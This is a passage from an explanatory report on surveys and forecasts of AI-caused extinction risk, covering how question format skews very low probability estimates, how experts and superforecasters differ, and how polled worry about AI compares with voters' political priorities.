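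The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which had the larger effect. Testing them separately would require four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with only one group in each pair seeing the examples of rare events. People can still give tiny answers in percentages, though, and the public's median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001% in that format.

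The smaller numbers are not necessarily closer to people's real opinion than the larger ones, because many respondents probably had no number in mind until somebody asked for one. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

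#### Whether experts would do the same

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Yarrow Bouchard's (2025) critique of the expert panel, cites the experiment as evidence that a question's presentation could distort the panel's answers too. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel report, replied that the experiment revealed a problem with measuring very low probabilities, which is different from the general effects of wording. He added that the institute was testing the panel for such effects.

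Murphy's distinction suggests that the format should have little effect on an 80% estimate for AGI by 2100, because people are used to thinking about chances of that size. It could affect estimates of extinction much more.

Superforecasters are probably the least affected by how the question is asked, since they work with probabilities regularly and are evidently willing to give very small ones. In the tournament, which used percentages, the highest of 88 superforecasters' estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI-risk specialists have thought about their estimate before anyone asks, and someone who has argued for years that the risk is 25% is unlikely to write "1 in 15 million" after reading about the risk from lightning.

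The machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys may be more like the college graduates. They know far more about AI, but most haven't thought much about smarter-than-human machines, and technical knowledge doesn't prevent anchoring. Even a much weaker effect would matter. If odds and examples lowered an expert's estimate only a thousandfold, 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. Grace doubts the effect is so large among researchers, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

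### Worry and priority

Most people who think AI could end humanity don't treat it as a leading political issue. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction through AI likely, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI, so expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to voters' priorities, though rounding makes these fractions imprecise.

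These voters may have said "likely" without much conviction, or may think extinction is too far away to affect their vote. They may also think politicians can do nothing about it, like the truck driver who said he had no control over how AI would evolve. Similarly, many researchers gave extinction a 10% chance, but very few named it as their main worry.

AI ranks higher when people can name more concerns. In June 2026, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ranking it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states (GZERO Media, 2026). But "AI development" covers unemployment and fraud as well as extinction, and a concern about the next five years may not decide how someone votes.

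Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When the poll compared two threats, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers.

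People also rank AI low among possible causes of human extinction. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that when respondents in several Western countries picked the three most likely causes from a list, 9–16% in each country included robots or AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war.
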